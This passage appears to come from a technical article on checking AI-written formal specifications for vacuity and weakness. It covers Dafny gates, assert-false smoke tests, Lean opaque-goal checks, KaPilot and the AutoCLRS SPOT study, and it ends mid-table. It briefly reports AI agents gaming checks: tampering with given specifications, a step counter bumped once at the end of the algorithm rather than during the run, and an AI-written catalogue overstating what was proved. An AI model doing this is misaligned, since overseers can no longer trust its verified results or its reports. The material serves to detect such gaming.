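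Most of these programs worked anyway. 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's original tests, and 77.4% passed HumanEval+, an extended suite with roughly 80 times as many tests. At least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny had accepted therefore failed HumanEval+. The 99.1% verification rate was a badly misleading measure of correctness, and the tests were a better one.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. Writing a postcondition probably didn't make the code worse. Postconditions were optional, and the model may have included them more often on difficult problems. They were more common in the harder collections, which fits that explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues did not compare problems of equal difficulty.

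They think the example in the prompt is a plausible cause of the missing postconditions, since the model was shown a method without one and mostly wrote methods without one. The share of programs that passed the gate stayed small and steady, which also fits this explanation. On harder problems the model wrote more postconditions, but it hardly ever put their definitions in a specification. Nobody has reported a proper test, which would change only the example in the prompt. The study used a single model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

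The problem is using Dafny's acceptance rate to summarise the programs when, for most of them, Dafny had nothing to prove about their results. Vempaty and colleagues do not fault the original pipeline. Li and colleagues had judged their prototype by tests, not by how often Dafny accepted its output. With an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 77% of HumanEval, compared with 86% when the same model wrote Python directly.

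### Programs that pass the gate and fail their tests

VCG runs the gate as part of its proof loop. One AI agent divides the request into components, and others write the specification, the code and the proof for each. A component that verifies but fails the gate loses the label "verified". All 18,008 verified components that VCG produced across the study's five benchmarks passed the gate.

This design guarantees a perfect score, so the score is no evidence about the quality of the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues assessed that quality by running the finished programs on hidden tests. They used two collections of Rust problems because VCG's Rust version requires a proof for every component. The Python version substitutes unverified code when a proof fails, so that code could cause a failed test.

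| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 208 | 687 |
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A program that meets its specification may fail a test because the specification is flawed, but the failure can also have other causes. The translation from Dafny to Rust may contain a bug, the code that passes inputs to the program may garble them, the expected answer may be wrong, or the program may be too slow. Vempaty and colleagues list such causes but do not estimate how much each contributed.

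Figures from VCG's Python version suggest that the other causes matter. On LiveCodeBench v6, about 33% of attempts failed. Emergence AI divides these into wrong answers (3% of all attempts), runtime errors (12%), timeouts (10%) and failures of the test system or the pipeline (8%). These figures include unverified code, so they don't apply directly to the Rust programs. Bad specifications could also cause some of the runtime errors, for instance if a precondition excludes an input that the tests use. Still, wrong answers were the smallest group, which doesn't fit well with the company's view that its main problem is specifications drifting from the requirement.

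Testing the specification directly gives clearer evidence. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) give each problem an expert-reviewed reference specification. To pass their end-to-end measure, a program must have a precondition equivalent to the reference, a postcondition that accepts right results and rejects wrong ones (which they test with Post2Exe), code that passes the tests, and a valid proof. Vempaty and colleagues applied this measure to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 (40.7%) passed.

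The other 781 programs had working code and an accepted proof, so most of them presumably failed on the precondition or the postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues do not break the number down. Some of the 781 specifications may not be weak, because the measure also rejects preconditions that allow more inputs than the reference does, and proving a program correct on extra inputs is not a flaw. Still, the result suggests that a proof, passing tests and a reference to the specification are not enough. The code in these programs may be correct, but a wrong program could meet the same specification, so a later revision could introduce an error that the verifier would not detect.

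### Checks when the specification is fixed in advance

A different set of checks suits a system that receives its specification from somebody else. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, gave an AI agent 250 contest problems, each with a Dafny specification, and asked for code and a proof. The agent has no specification to write, but it could alter the one it was given. Each attempt therefore has to pass four checks:

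1. Every precondition and postcondition in the original file must still be present. The agent may add others, since helper methods need their own.
2. A text search must find no `assume` statements or other constructs that bypass the proof.
3. Dafny must verify the file.
4. A language model, acting as a reviewer, must find no other form of cheating, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true.

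The fourth check covers a case that Vempaty and colleagues' gate misses, though the check depends on a language model's judgement. The first check would miss an agent that kept every original line of `Largest` but made the specification vacuous by adding `requires |a| < 0`. Breen and colleagues prevent this on the 250 contest problems by counting a solution only if the supplied specification is unchanged.

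These checks protect a specification from tampering but don't help if it was wrong from the start. A language model had helped to draft the 250 specifications, so Breen and colleagues examined them too. In the released set, an automatic check found no missing or trivially true postconditions. A language model compared each specification with the original problem and flagged 14 (5.6%) as mismatched. One described a selection of objects but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. No check for missing or trivial postconditions could have caught this error, because the postcondition was present and ruled out many wrong answers. The researchers corrected all 14.

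They also tried to verify programs that were obviously wrong. None of their placeholder programs verified. In 234 cases they could also alter a program to return a constant or empty result, and none of those verified either. If any of these programs had verified, that would have proved its specification vacuous or weak. The failures are reassuring but less conclusive, because a program may have met its specification and failed only because Dafny needed a hint.

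The agent solved 56.4% of the problems. Breen and colleagues then translated its verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contest's tests. Of the 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 failed. All the failures were for exceeding the time or memory limit, not for wrong answers. The specifications didn't require speed, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easy to prove, and Dafny's translation into Python slowed them further. These results support the caution about VCG's failed tests. They also suggest that verified code seldom gives wrong answers when people have reviewed the specification, although a program that runs out of time on one test may never reach another that it would get wrong.

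### Named conditions that are always true

A verifier can catch some of the always-true predicates that pass the gate, without relying on a language model to judge them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, includes a check that tries to prove each statement with Lean's simplest automatic methods. If one succeeds, the system flags the statement as possibly empty.

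The same idea works in Dafny. To test `IsSortOf`, the reviewer asks Dafny to prove that it holds for any two lists whatever:

```
lemma AnyResultPasses(a: seq<int>, r: seq<int>)
  ensures IsSortOf(a, r)
{ }
```

A lemma is a statement for Dafny to prove, and the empty braces mean that Dafny gets no hints. If the body of `IsSortOf` is `true`, Dafny accepts the lemma, which shows that the postcondition holds for every input and every result. With a proper definition of sorting, Dafny rejects the lemma. The test also works on an inline postcondition, which the reviewer can paste in after `ensures`. A rejection doesn't rule out an always-true postcondition, because Dafny may need a hint to prove some of them, such as that of `Split`.

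After a successful proof, Dafny can also report which statements the proof used. According to Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023), any statement that the proof did not use could change arbitrarily without making verification fail. In the version of `Sort` whose postcondition requires only a length of at least zero, the line that sets the result should be among the unused ones, so the reviewer can see that the postcondition doesn't depend on what the method returns. The report is less useful for a weak specification. If a sorting routine copies the first element over all the others and its postcondition requires only that the result is in order, the proof uses the copying, so nothing in the list of unused statements would look wrong.

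## Checking that the assumptions can be met

With the mistyped precondition `requires |a| < 0`, which no list meets, `Largest` can still pass both the gate and the test for always-true conditions because its postcondition is sound. A reviewer can find this fault by having the verifier try to prove a plainly false statement.

### Why contradictory assumptions prove anything

An automatic verifier proves a claim by showing that it has no counterexample. For the claim that P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)), a counterexample is an input x that meets P but whose result violates Q. If P contradicts itself, no input meets it, so there is no counterexample and the proof succeeds whatever the code does. In a proof assistant, contradictory hypotheses imply "false", which implies any conclusion. For the same reason, two specifications are trivially equivalent if neither can be met.

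Suppose a reviewer replaces Q with `false`, a condition that never holds. Any input that meets P is then a counterexample, so the verifier can prove `false` only if no input meets P. If the proof succeeds, the original proof is worthless.

The solver behind the verifier can also give up, which complicates the reading of a failure. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, describe the possible answers for Frama-C, a verifier for C programs:

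| Solver's answer | In an ordinary proof | In an attempt to prove `false` |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample exists | The claim holds | The assumptions contradict each other |
| A counterexample exists | The claim fails | The assumptions can be met |
| Unknown, or out of time | Nothing is settled | Nothing is settled |

### From a passing proof to a repair

Dafny accepts `IndexOfLargest` with a body that returns −1, because the method's two preconditions contradict each other. To test the preconditions, the reviewer adds one line at the start of the body:

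```
method IndexOfLargest(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires x in a
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] < x
  ensures 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] == x
{
  assert false;
  i := -1;
}
```

Dafny verifies this version too. Only the preconditions come before the assertion, so they must be the source of the contradiction. If the reviewer deletes either precondition, Dafny rejects the assertion, so neither is contradictory on its own. Changing `a[k] < x` to `a[k] <= x` fixes the contradiction.

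With the repaired precondition, Dafny rejects `assert false`, as it should. The reviewer then has to delete the assertion and verify again, because after a failed assertion Dafny checks the remaining code as if the assertion had held, and anything can be proved from `false`. Dafny then reports that −1 is not a position in the list, an error that the contradiction had hidden.

### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

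Hardware engineers met this problem decades ago in model checking, where a tool explores the states a chip design can reach and checks the design against formulas about sequences of events, such as "every request eventually receives a grant". If a design error prevents any request from being sent, this formula passes.

In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM described a way to detect vacuous passes automatically. They reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

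Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, observed that most model checkers give a counterexample when a formula fails but no comparable evidence when it passes. They gave a more general definition of vacuity, in which a design satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of the formula does not affect the outcome. A part does not affect the outcome if replacing it with any other formula gives the same verdict.

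If the part occurs only once, the check needs only one replacement, either `true` or `false`, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. In the example, replacing "receives a grant" with `false` gives a formula that passes only if there are no requests. Replacing "there is a request" with `true` gives one that passes only if grants keep coming whether or not there are requests.

Both replacements also work for programs. Replacing the postcondition with `false` exposed the problem in `IndexOfLargest`. Replacing the precondition with `true` shows whether the proof needs the precondition.

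Later experience was less clear-cut than IBM's first report. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. It also reports that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, so engineers may wait a long time for a result that doesn't interest them. The 20% figure comes from hardware designs of the 1990s, so it is not an estimate of the rate in AI-written programs.

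### Contradictions in the middle of a program

A precondition is not the only thing that a verifier assumes. After a call to another function, it also assumes that function's postcondition. The following code adapts an example by Dafny's developers, in which somebody has specified a search function but not yet written it:

```
method Search(s: seq<int>, v: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (p: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
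  ensures lo < p < hi

method Caller()
{
  var s := [8, 9];
  var p := Search(s, 9, 0, 1);
  assert s[p] == 8;
}
```

The call must return a position strictly between 0 and 1, but no whole number lies there. After the call, Dafny can therefore prove anything, including that a search for 9 found 8. An `assert false` at the start of `Caller` would fail because Dafny has no contradictory assumption yet, but the same line after the call would succeed.

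This could not have happened if Dafny had verified a body for `Search`, because the body would have had to return a suitable position for every permitted input. The danger comes from specifications without verified code, such as those for outside libraries. `dafny audit` lists these specifications, so its report also shows where to put the assertions.

With the option `-wp-smoke-tests`, Frama-C places such tests automatically, trying to prove `false` at the start of each function and loop, after calls and in each branch. To save time, it skips points in straight-line code where the result would be the same as at the previous point. The tests find contradictory preconditions, calls to functions with impossible specifications, branches that can never run and, where the verifier does not check termination, loops that never end.

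Blanchard and colleagues describe a project at Thales that used Frama-C to verify a virtual machine for smart cards. The machine has over 7,000 lines of C and over 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, which added about 20 minutes to a proof that took over four hours. It proved `false` in 37 of them. All 37 concerned code that could not run under the assumptions for that version of the product, and the team judged that none was a mistake.

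Those results describe a specification near the end of a long project, so they do not measure how many mistakes the tests had caught earlier. Blanchard and colleagues found the tests very useful for catching specification errors early. The tests also exposed contradictions in Frama-C's own library of axioms, and its developers have since replaced most of those axioms with statements they prove.

### Checking whether a proof used its goal

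Dafny can look for contradictory assumptions without attempting a second proof. To prove a goal, it gives the solver the assumptions and the negation of the goal, and the solver shows that they cannot all be true. The solver can also return a subset of these statements that already conflict. If the subset does not include the negated goal, the assumptions conflict among themselves, and the proof would have worked for any goal.

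Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe this analysis, which they implemented in Boogie, the language into which Dafny translates programs before proving them. They regard it as somewhat more efficient than inserting `assert false`, and it also shows which assumptions the proof did not need. The main options are:

| Tool | Option | What a warning means |
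|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | `-wp-smoke-tests` | Frama-C proved `false` at this point, so no permitted run reaches it |
| Boogie | Smoke testing | Boogie proved an inserted `assert false` |
| Dafny | `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` | The proof did not use its goal, because the assumptions conflict or no permitted run reaches this point |
| Dafny | `--warn-redundant-assumptions` | No proof used this precondition or `assume` statement |

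In early experiments, Dafny's analysis added about 30% to verification time. The analysis can miss a contradiction because the solver does not always return the smallest conflicting subset. If the subset includes the negated goal unnecessarily, Dafny gives no warning.

The warning about redundant assumptions can also reveal a missing postcondition. Dafny's developers show a binary search that has a sorted array as a precondition but has no postcondition. Dafny has to prove only that the search stays within the array, which does not depend on the order of the elements, so it reports the precondition as redundant. But a binary search does need a sorted array to find the right element, so if the user wants the element found, it is better to add the postcondition that makes the precondition necessary than to delete the precondition.

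### Adding a false postcondition to AI-written contracts

An AI system can run the test itself and act on the result. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *KAPILOT*, do this for unsafe Rust, code in which the programmer may bypass some of the compiler's memory-safety checks. Their system, KaPilot, uses language models to write specifications from a function's documentation. It deliberately withholds the code, so that the models do not copy its mistakes into the specification. The verifier is Kani, and the vacuity test has three steps:

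1. Kani verifies the function against the generated specification.
2. KaPilot adds the postcondition `#[kani::ensures(|_| false)]`, which no result can satisfy, and runs Kani again.
3. If the second run fails, KaPilot keeps the specification as a candidate. If it succeeds, KaPilot tells the language model that the specification is vacuous and asks for a new one.

A failure in the second run is more informative in Kani than in Dafny. Kani searches exhaustively within set limits, so it normally fails because it has found an input that meets the precondition and lets the function run to its end.

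The test caught a mistake in a specification for `as_flattened`, a function in Rust's standard library that turns a list of arrays, each of length N, into one long list. Some Rust types take up no memory, so a list of such elements can be so long that its length exceeds the largest number the computer can store. The documentation forbids this. In simplified notation, the model first wrote the precondition as `zero_sized && fits`, then corrected it to `!zero_sized || fits`.

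Here `zero_sized` is true if the element type takes up no memory, and `fits` is true if the computer can store the total length. The first attempt required both. For an ordinary type, such as whole numbers, `zero_sized` is false, so no input met the precondition and Kani accepted even the false postcondition. The correction requires `fits` only when `zero_sized` is true.

The original precondition permitted inputs for types that take up no memory, but none for ordinary types. The test found this mistake because Kani checks a function like this for one concrete type at a time. If a single proof had covered all types, those that take up no memory would have met the precondition and the test would have missed the mistake.

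KaPilot's overall results show how many specifications pass the test but have other faults. Wang, Ling and colleagues tried it on 54 standard-library functions for which experts had written specifications. With GPT-5, it produced specifications that Kani verified for 48 of them. Two of the researchers compared these with the experts' versions and judged 17 of the 48 inadequate. Seven had a stricter precondition than the expert's, 14 had a weaker or different postcondition, and four of these had both faults. KaPilot had already screened its candidates for contradictions, but a precondition can be too strict and still be possible to meet.

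### An opaque goal in Lean

In Lean, a person or AI system usually writes out the proof's steps, which makes another version of the test possible. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Anna Mei and Michael Douglas replace the statement that a finished proof was meant to prove with an opaque placeholder, about which Lean knows nothing, and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof cannot have depended on the original statement, most likely because its hypotheses are contradictory.

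They developed the check after finding a contradiction in their own work, a translation of a standard reference on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero. It considers only the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, lists them in order of increasing absolute value, and gives approximate formulas for those far down the list. The AI-written Lean version had these two hypotheses, among others:

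- The sequence contains every zero whose real and imaginary parts are both positive.
- The real parts of the zeros in the sequence keep increasing.

No sequence can satisfy both hypotheses. The imaginary parts of the zeros shrink towards 0 along the sequence. The function is also symmetric, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is too. Reflecting the distant zeros therefore gives zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The first hypothesis requires all of these to appear in the sequence, but the second rules out any zero with a smaller real part than the first term.

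The mistake was to order the zeros by real part instead of absolute value, which is easy to miss because the real parts of the zeros in the formulas do increase. Mei and Douglas had one language model compare the Lean statement with the source directly. A second model translated the Lean into English without seeing the comments, and a third compared that English with the source. Both models that made comparisons judged the statement faithful, the statement passed the study's other evaluation methods, and the proof compiled. Only the opaque-goal check flagged the statement. Mei and Douglas built that check because a review of the proof had already found the contradiction, so its success here is not an independent test.

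In a broader trial, Mei and Douglas ran their vacuity checks, which also flag statements that Lean's simplest methods can prove, on RLM25, a set of 617 statements from research-level mathematics projects. The checks flagged 12 statements. Experts found real defects in four and judged the other eight false alarms. Some correct statements are easy to prove, and the researchers say they still need a better way to separate these from empty ones.

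The opaque-goal check needs a complete proof, so it could not be run on two other tested collections. It can also miss a contradiction in the hypotheses that the proof does not use, because the same steps will then fail to prove the opaque statement and Lean will reject the proof. Trying to prove `false` directly could still find the contradiction.

### When the attempt to prove "false" fails

A failed attempt to prove `false` does not show that the assumptions are consistent, because the solver may have stopped before finding a proof. In the smart-card project, 37 tests proved `false`. Frama-C needed a solver for six of them, and the rest were simple enough to settle without one. The solver proved only one of the six when limited to one second per test, but all six when allowed two seconds. Limits of three, five and ten seconds revealed no more contradictions, which is reassuring but does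 not prove that the remaining assumptions were consistent.

A witness gives the missing evidence. For the repaired `IndexOfLargest`, the reviewer can choose a list and a value, and run the preconditions on them:

```
method Main()
{
  var a, x := [5, 3, 7], 7;
  expect x in a;
  expect forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= x;
}
```

The compiled program runs to the end, so at least one input meets the preconditions. With the original `<`, it would stop with an error for any values the reviewer chose.

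Some preconditions cannot be run, for example because they concern infinitely many numbers. In that case, the reviewer can write a method that calls `IndexOfLargest([5, 3, 7], 7)` and have Dafny prove that the call meets the preconditions. This proof is weaker evidence if the file contains unproved axioms, because contradictory axioms would let Dafny prove the same thing whatever the preconditions were.

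One witness shows only that the specification allows at least one input. If a sorting routine's precondition forbids repeated elements, the witness [3, 1, 2] would pass the check, although the user may well have lists with repeated elements. Witnesses should therefore come from the requirement and include cases that a careless precondition might exclude, such as an empty list, a list of one element and [2, 1, 2].

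None of these tests detects a postcondition that is always true. The version of `Sort` that promises only a length of at least zero has no precondition, so every list is a witness and the attempt to prove `false` fails, just as it would for a perfect specification. To test for both faults together, the reviewer can add the precondition to the lemma `AnyResultPasses` from the previous section. For the mistyped `Largest`, it becomes:

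```
lemma AnyResultPasses(a: seq<int>, m: int)
  requires |a| < 0
  ensures m in a && forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{ }
```

The lemma now states that every result is acceptable for every permitted input, which is the definition of a vacuous specification. Dafny proves it here because no list is permitted, and it would prove the corresponding lemma for `Sort` because every result has a length of at least zero. Trying to prove `false` from the precondition alone then shows whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault.

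## Proving small tests from the specification: the Microsoft Research study

A specification that is not vacuous can still accept wrong results. For example, `ensures Sorted(r)` accepts [3, 3, 3] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2]. A reviewer can expose such a weakness by choosing a concrete input, working out the right result by hand, and having the verifier try to prove from the specification alone that the function returns it. Swamy and Lahiri, both at Microsoft Research, call a program that does this a small proof-oriented test, or SPOT. In April 2026 they reported the results of using such tests on AutoCLRS, the textbook project in which AI agents wrote every specification, program and proof.

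### A test that the verifier proves without running the code

In Dafny, a SPOT for a sorting function could look like this:

```
method TestSort()
{
  var r := Sort([3, 1, 2]);
  assert r == [1, 2, 3];
}
```

An ordinary test would run `Sort` on the list and compare the result with [1, 2, 3]. Dafny runs nothing. It has to prove the assertion for every result that the specification of `Sort` allows, and it ignores the body of `Sort`, as it ignored the body of `Abs` when a caller asserted that `Abs(3)` is 3. For an input a and an expected result b, the two tests establish different things:

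| Test | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | f(a) = b |
| SPOT | P(a) holds, and for every y, Q(a, y) implies y = b |

If the verifier has also accepted the code, f(a) is one of the results that Q allows, so a proved SPOT implies that the ordinary test would pass. The converse is false. Suppose that `Sort` is a correct merge sort whose postcondition requires only that the result be in order. The ordinary test passes, but the SPOT fails because the specification also allows [3, 3, 3]. Dafny would therefore accept a later version of the code that returned [3, 3, 3].

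A SPOT also fails on a vacuous specification. If no input meets the precondition, Dafny rejects the call, and if the postcondition is always true, Dafny rejects the assertion. But a postcondition that no result satisfies makes the SPOT pass, because there is no y to check. No terminating code could meet such a postcondition, so this matters only for functions whose body the verifier has not checked, such as `Search` in the previous section.

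If the proof fails, the verifier may only need a hint. The reviewer can rule that out by finding a wrong result that meets the postcondition, such as [3, 3, 3] here.

Swamy and Lahiri describe the method as folklore and connect it with "two-sided" specifications, an idea that the DeepSpec research project popularised in the last decade. A specification is two-sided if the code provably meets it and it is strong enough to prove properties of programs that call the code. A vacuous specification easily meets the first requirement but fails the second. Other researchers had already used provable tests to evaluate specifications, and Lahiri had worked on checking specifications symbolically against known inputs and outputs. The obstacle was the labour of writing a proof for every test, and AI agents have now largely removed it.

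### AutoCLRS before the tests

AutoCLRS is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote *Introduction to Algorithms*. By March 2026 it contained 52 algorithms and data structures from 22 chapters of the book, written in F* and Pulse. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced the first 10,000 lines quickly, and most of the following month went into criticising and strengthening what they had proved.

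Dijkstra's algorithm shows how much strengthening the specifications needed. It works on a graph, a set of points called vertices joined by edges, where each edge has a length or weight, and it finds the shortest distance from a starting vertex to every other vertex. Among the versions that Swamy describes are these:

| Version | What the specification required of the distances | A wrong result that it accepted |
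|---|---|---|
| First | The distance from the start to itself is at most 0 | Any distances at all for the other vertices |
| Intermediate | Each distance is at most the true shortest distance | 0 for every vertex |
| Later | Each distance equals the true shortest distance | None |

Another intermediate version returned an extra flag and guaranteed a property of the distances only if the flag was true. The code computed the flag in a pointless loop at the end. AI reviewers missed the problem in several rounds of review, and Swamy found it by reading the specification. Swamy gave feedback on this one algorithm about a dozen times.

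A SPOT would have exposed the first two versions in the table. In a graph with two vertices joined by an edge of length 5, the correct distance to the second vertex is 5. Both specifications also allow 0, so neither is enough to prove that the answer is 5. Swamy and Lahiri introduced the tests only after the agents had written most of the code, and by then the specification for Dijkstra's algorithm was no longer one of the weak ones.

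### The insertion sort test

Insertion sort takes the elements of a list one at a time and moves each into its place among those already sorted. The agents' version is in Pulse and sorts an array in place. A Dafny version of the specification and its test would look roughly like this:

```
method InsertionSort(a: seq<int>)
  returns (r: seq<int>, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(a)
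  ensures steps <= |a| * (|a| - 1) / 2

lemma OnlyOneResult(r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset([3, 1, 2])
  ensures r == [1, 2, 3]

method TestInsertionSort() returns (pass: bool)
  ensures pass
{
  var r: seq<int>;
  ghost var steps: nat;
  r, steps := InsertionSort([3, 1, 2]);
  OnlyOneResult(r);
  assert steps <= 3;
  pass := r == [1, 2, 3];
}
```

The listing omits the body of the sort, which the test is not allowed to use. It also omits the proof of the lemma, which a real test must include because Dafny treats a lemma without a proof as an assumption.

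After the call, Dafny can use only the two `ensures` lines of `InsertionSort`. They guarantee that `r` is in order and contains the elements 3, 1 and 2, but neither line contains the list [1, 2, 3]. The lemma proves that `r` must be that list, since three different numbers can be arranged in six orders and only one is ascending. Unlike the earlier count of 27 lists, the lemma covers lists of any length containing any whole numbers, so it also rules out results such as [1, 2, 3, 10].

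The agents' proof of this lemma, `completeness_sort3`, takes a few lines in the original. Without it, the solver might not find the argument, and the test could fail even though the specification is precise. If the specification had required only that the result be sorted, the lemma would be unprovable, because [3, 3, 3] would be a counterexample.

The assertion about `steps` checks the limit on comparisons. Inserting the second element takes at most one comparison and inserting the third takes at most two, so three elements need at most 1 + 2 = 3, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n = 3. The list [3, 1, 2] reaches this limit because the algorithm compares 1 with 3 and moves 1 to the front, then compares 2 with 3 and with 1 and places 2 between them.

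This part of the test is much weaker evidence than the part about sorting. `steps` is a ghost variable, so it equals the number of comparisons only if the code adds one to it at every comparison. Code that never changed the counter would report 0 steps, and the proof that 0 is at most 3 would succeed. F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics* therefore tells reviewers to read the implementation and check that it counts every comparison and never lowers the counter. In early versions of AutoCLRS, Swamy had seen agents add one large number to the counter at the end of the algorithm instead of counting as it ran.

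The proof requires `pass`, in the last line of the test, to be true for every result that the specification allows. The comparison in that line is also ordinary code, which Pulse translates into C along with the sort, so a developer can compile and run the test. If the test returned false despite the proof, something outside the proof would be wrong, such as the translation into C or the specification's model of the machine. Swamy and Lahiri recall Donald Knuth's warning about a program that he had "only proved" correct, not tried. Running the test cannot check the number of comparisons, because the C code has no ghost variables.

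### Gaps in 8 of the 52 algorithms

Swamy and Lahiri had agents write SPOTs for everything in AutoCLRS. The first run revealed specification gaps in 8 of the 52 algorithms and data structures (about 15%). The table compares each gap with what a March catalogue listed as proved. An AI review produced that catalogue, and Swamy advised readers to take it "with a big grain of salt".

| Algorithm or data structure | Listed as proved in March | Gap found in April | Rating |
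|---|---|---|---|
| Hash table, which stores keys in an array | Lookup of the value for a key | Insertion need not succeed | Weak insert |
| Binary search tree in an array, which keeps keys in order for fast searching | The set of keys, and the order of the tree | No guarantee that a search can reach an inserted key | Too weak |
| Union-find, which tracks which items belong to the same group | Its operations maintain the structure | The postcondition does not preserve a bound on "rank", a number used to keep the structure shallow | Moderate |
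| Breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance | Distances, and a tree of paths | The distances need not be the shortest | Weak |
| Depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before trying another | Times of visits, and a classification | The specification of the code does not give callers the theorems that the agents had proved | Weak |
| Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the cheapest edges that connect a graph | The result is a forest | The result need not connect the graph or be the cheapest | Weak |
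| Prim's algorithm, which does the same in another way | A spanning tree with correct keys | The postcondition accepts incorrect outputs | Critical |
| Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest distances when some weights may be negative | Shortest distances | The result is guaranteed only if a flag is true at run time | Moderate |

The study mostly describes weak specifications, not strictly vacuous ones. The hash table's specification, for example, was precise whenever insertion succeeded, and even the one for Prim's algorithm fixed some values in the output. The study is therefore not evidence that 15% of AI-written specifications are empty. A gap means that wrong code could have met the same specification, not that the actual code was wrong.

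The figure also doesn't measure how often agents write weak specifications on their own. These specifications had already gone through a month of AI review and human criticism, and the first version of Dijkstra's algorithm suggests that the rate was higher at the start. The rate in other projects may be higher or lower, since all 52 examples came from one textbook and were written with one set of tools.

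Some of the gaps would have been hard to notice by examining one function at a time. A search in the search tree follows a single path down from the top. If the specification of insertion guarantees only that the key is somewhere in the array, it may look adequate by itself, but a caller cannot prove that a later search will find the key. Union-find has a similar problem if one operation requires the bound on rank and the operation before it does not guarantee that the bound still holds. A test that inserts a key and then searches for it can reveal such a mismatch, so a reviewer should test sequences of calls as well as single calls.

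A forest is a set of edges that contains no loop. A specification for Kruskal's algorithm that required only a forest would accept a program that selected no edges, since an empty set has no loop. The March catalogue described this specification accurately, but readers would have noticed the omission only if they knew what the algorithm was for.

The catalogue listed a spanning tree as proved for Prim's algorithm, but the agents that wrote the test found no such property in the postcondition. Although the specification may have changed between March and April, the discrepancy is a reason to trust an attempted proof more than an AI system's summary of what a specification guarantees.

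### A hash table that could always refuse

The hash table in AutoCLRS stores its keys in an array of fixed size. If the place for a new key is already taken, the table tries later places until it finds a free one. Insertion can fail when the array is full, so the function returns a flag to report whether it succeeded. In Dafny notation, with `Table` and `Contains` defined elsewhere, the original specification amounted to this:

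```
method Insert(t: Table, k: int) returns (ok: bool, u: Table)
  ensures ok ==> Contains(u, k)
  ensures !ok ==> u == t
{ ok, u := false, t; }
```

If insertion succeeds, the key is in the new table `u`, and if it fails, the table is unchanged. As with the version of `Sort` that returned a flag, the specification doesn't limit when the function may report failure, so the body shown here meets it. The agents' real code did insert keys.

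Their test created a table with three places, inserted the key 0 and searched for it. A search that succeeds returns a position below 3. Simplified, the first version was:

```
var t := Create(3);
var ok, u := Insert(t, 0);
if ok {
  var i := Search(u, 0);
  assert i < 3;
}
```

The verifier should accept this version, because if `ok` is true, the key is in the table and the search finds it, and if `ok` is false, there is nothing to prove. The `if` is a sign of trouble, because inserting one key into an empty table with three places ought to succeed. The agent that wrote the test noted in a comment on the other branch that the specification did not guarantee success when places were free.

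Like a weak specification, a SPOT can therefore pass because its author allowed for the wrong result. Another agent could have written the same branch without a comment disclosing the problem. Reviewers should look for conditions that excuse a failure and check that the test states an expected result for every value the function returns.

After agents had repaired the specification and its proof, the branch was no longer necessary:

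```
var t := Create(3);
var ok, u := Insert(t, 0);
var i := Search(u, 0);
assert ok && i < 3;
```

The test now requires that insertion succeed and that the search find the key. A postcondition such as `ensures HasFreePlace(t) ==> ok` would be enough to prove that insertion succeeds, if the specification of `Create` guarantees a table with free places. In the Pulse version, the test returns a flag that combines the two conditions, and its postcondition requires that flag to be true.

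### Prim's algorithm on a triangle

Prim's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices of a graph without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest possible total weight. An electricity company might use one to connect a group of villages with the least cable.

The agents' test uses a triangle with vertices 0, 1 and 2. The edge between 0 and 1 has weight 1, the edge between 1 and 2 has weight 2, and the edge between 0 and 2 has weight 3. Any two of the three edges form a spanning tree, so there are three trees, with total weights of 3, 4 and 5. The right answer is the tree of weight 3, which leaves out the heaviest edge.

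The program describes its tree with two arrays. For each vertex, `parent` gives the neighbour through which the vertex joins the tree, and `key` gives the weight of the edge joining the two. The starting vertex is its own parent and has a key of 0. When the program starts from vertex 0, the correct output is `parent` = [0, 0, 1] and `key` = [0, 1, 2].

The postcondition was a predicate named `prim_correct`. The agents could not prove from it that the output was the tree of weight 3. They reported that it specified only the shapes of the arrays, the start vertex's key (0) and parent (itself), and a bound on the keys. It did not require the edges to connect the graph, avoid loops or have minimum weight, and it did not require the parents to be right.

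If each parent must at least be a vertex of the triangle, vertices 1 and 2 can each have three values, which gives nine possible `parent` arrays. The conditions in the agents' report exclude none of them, although only one is correct. Four of the nine show the range:

| `parent` | Edges in the output | Total weight | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | 0–1 and 1–2 | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
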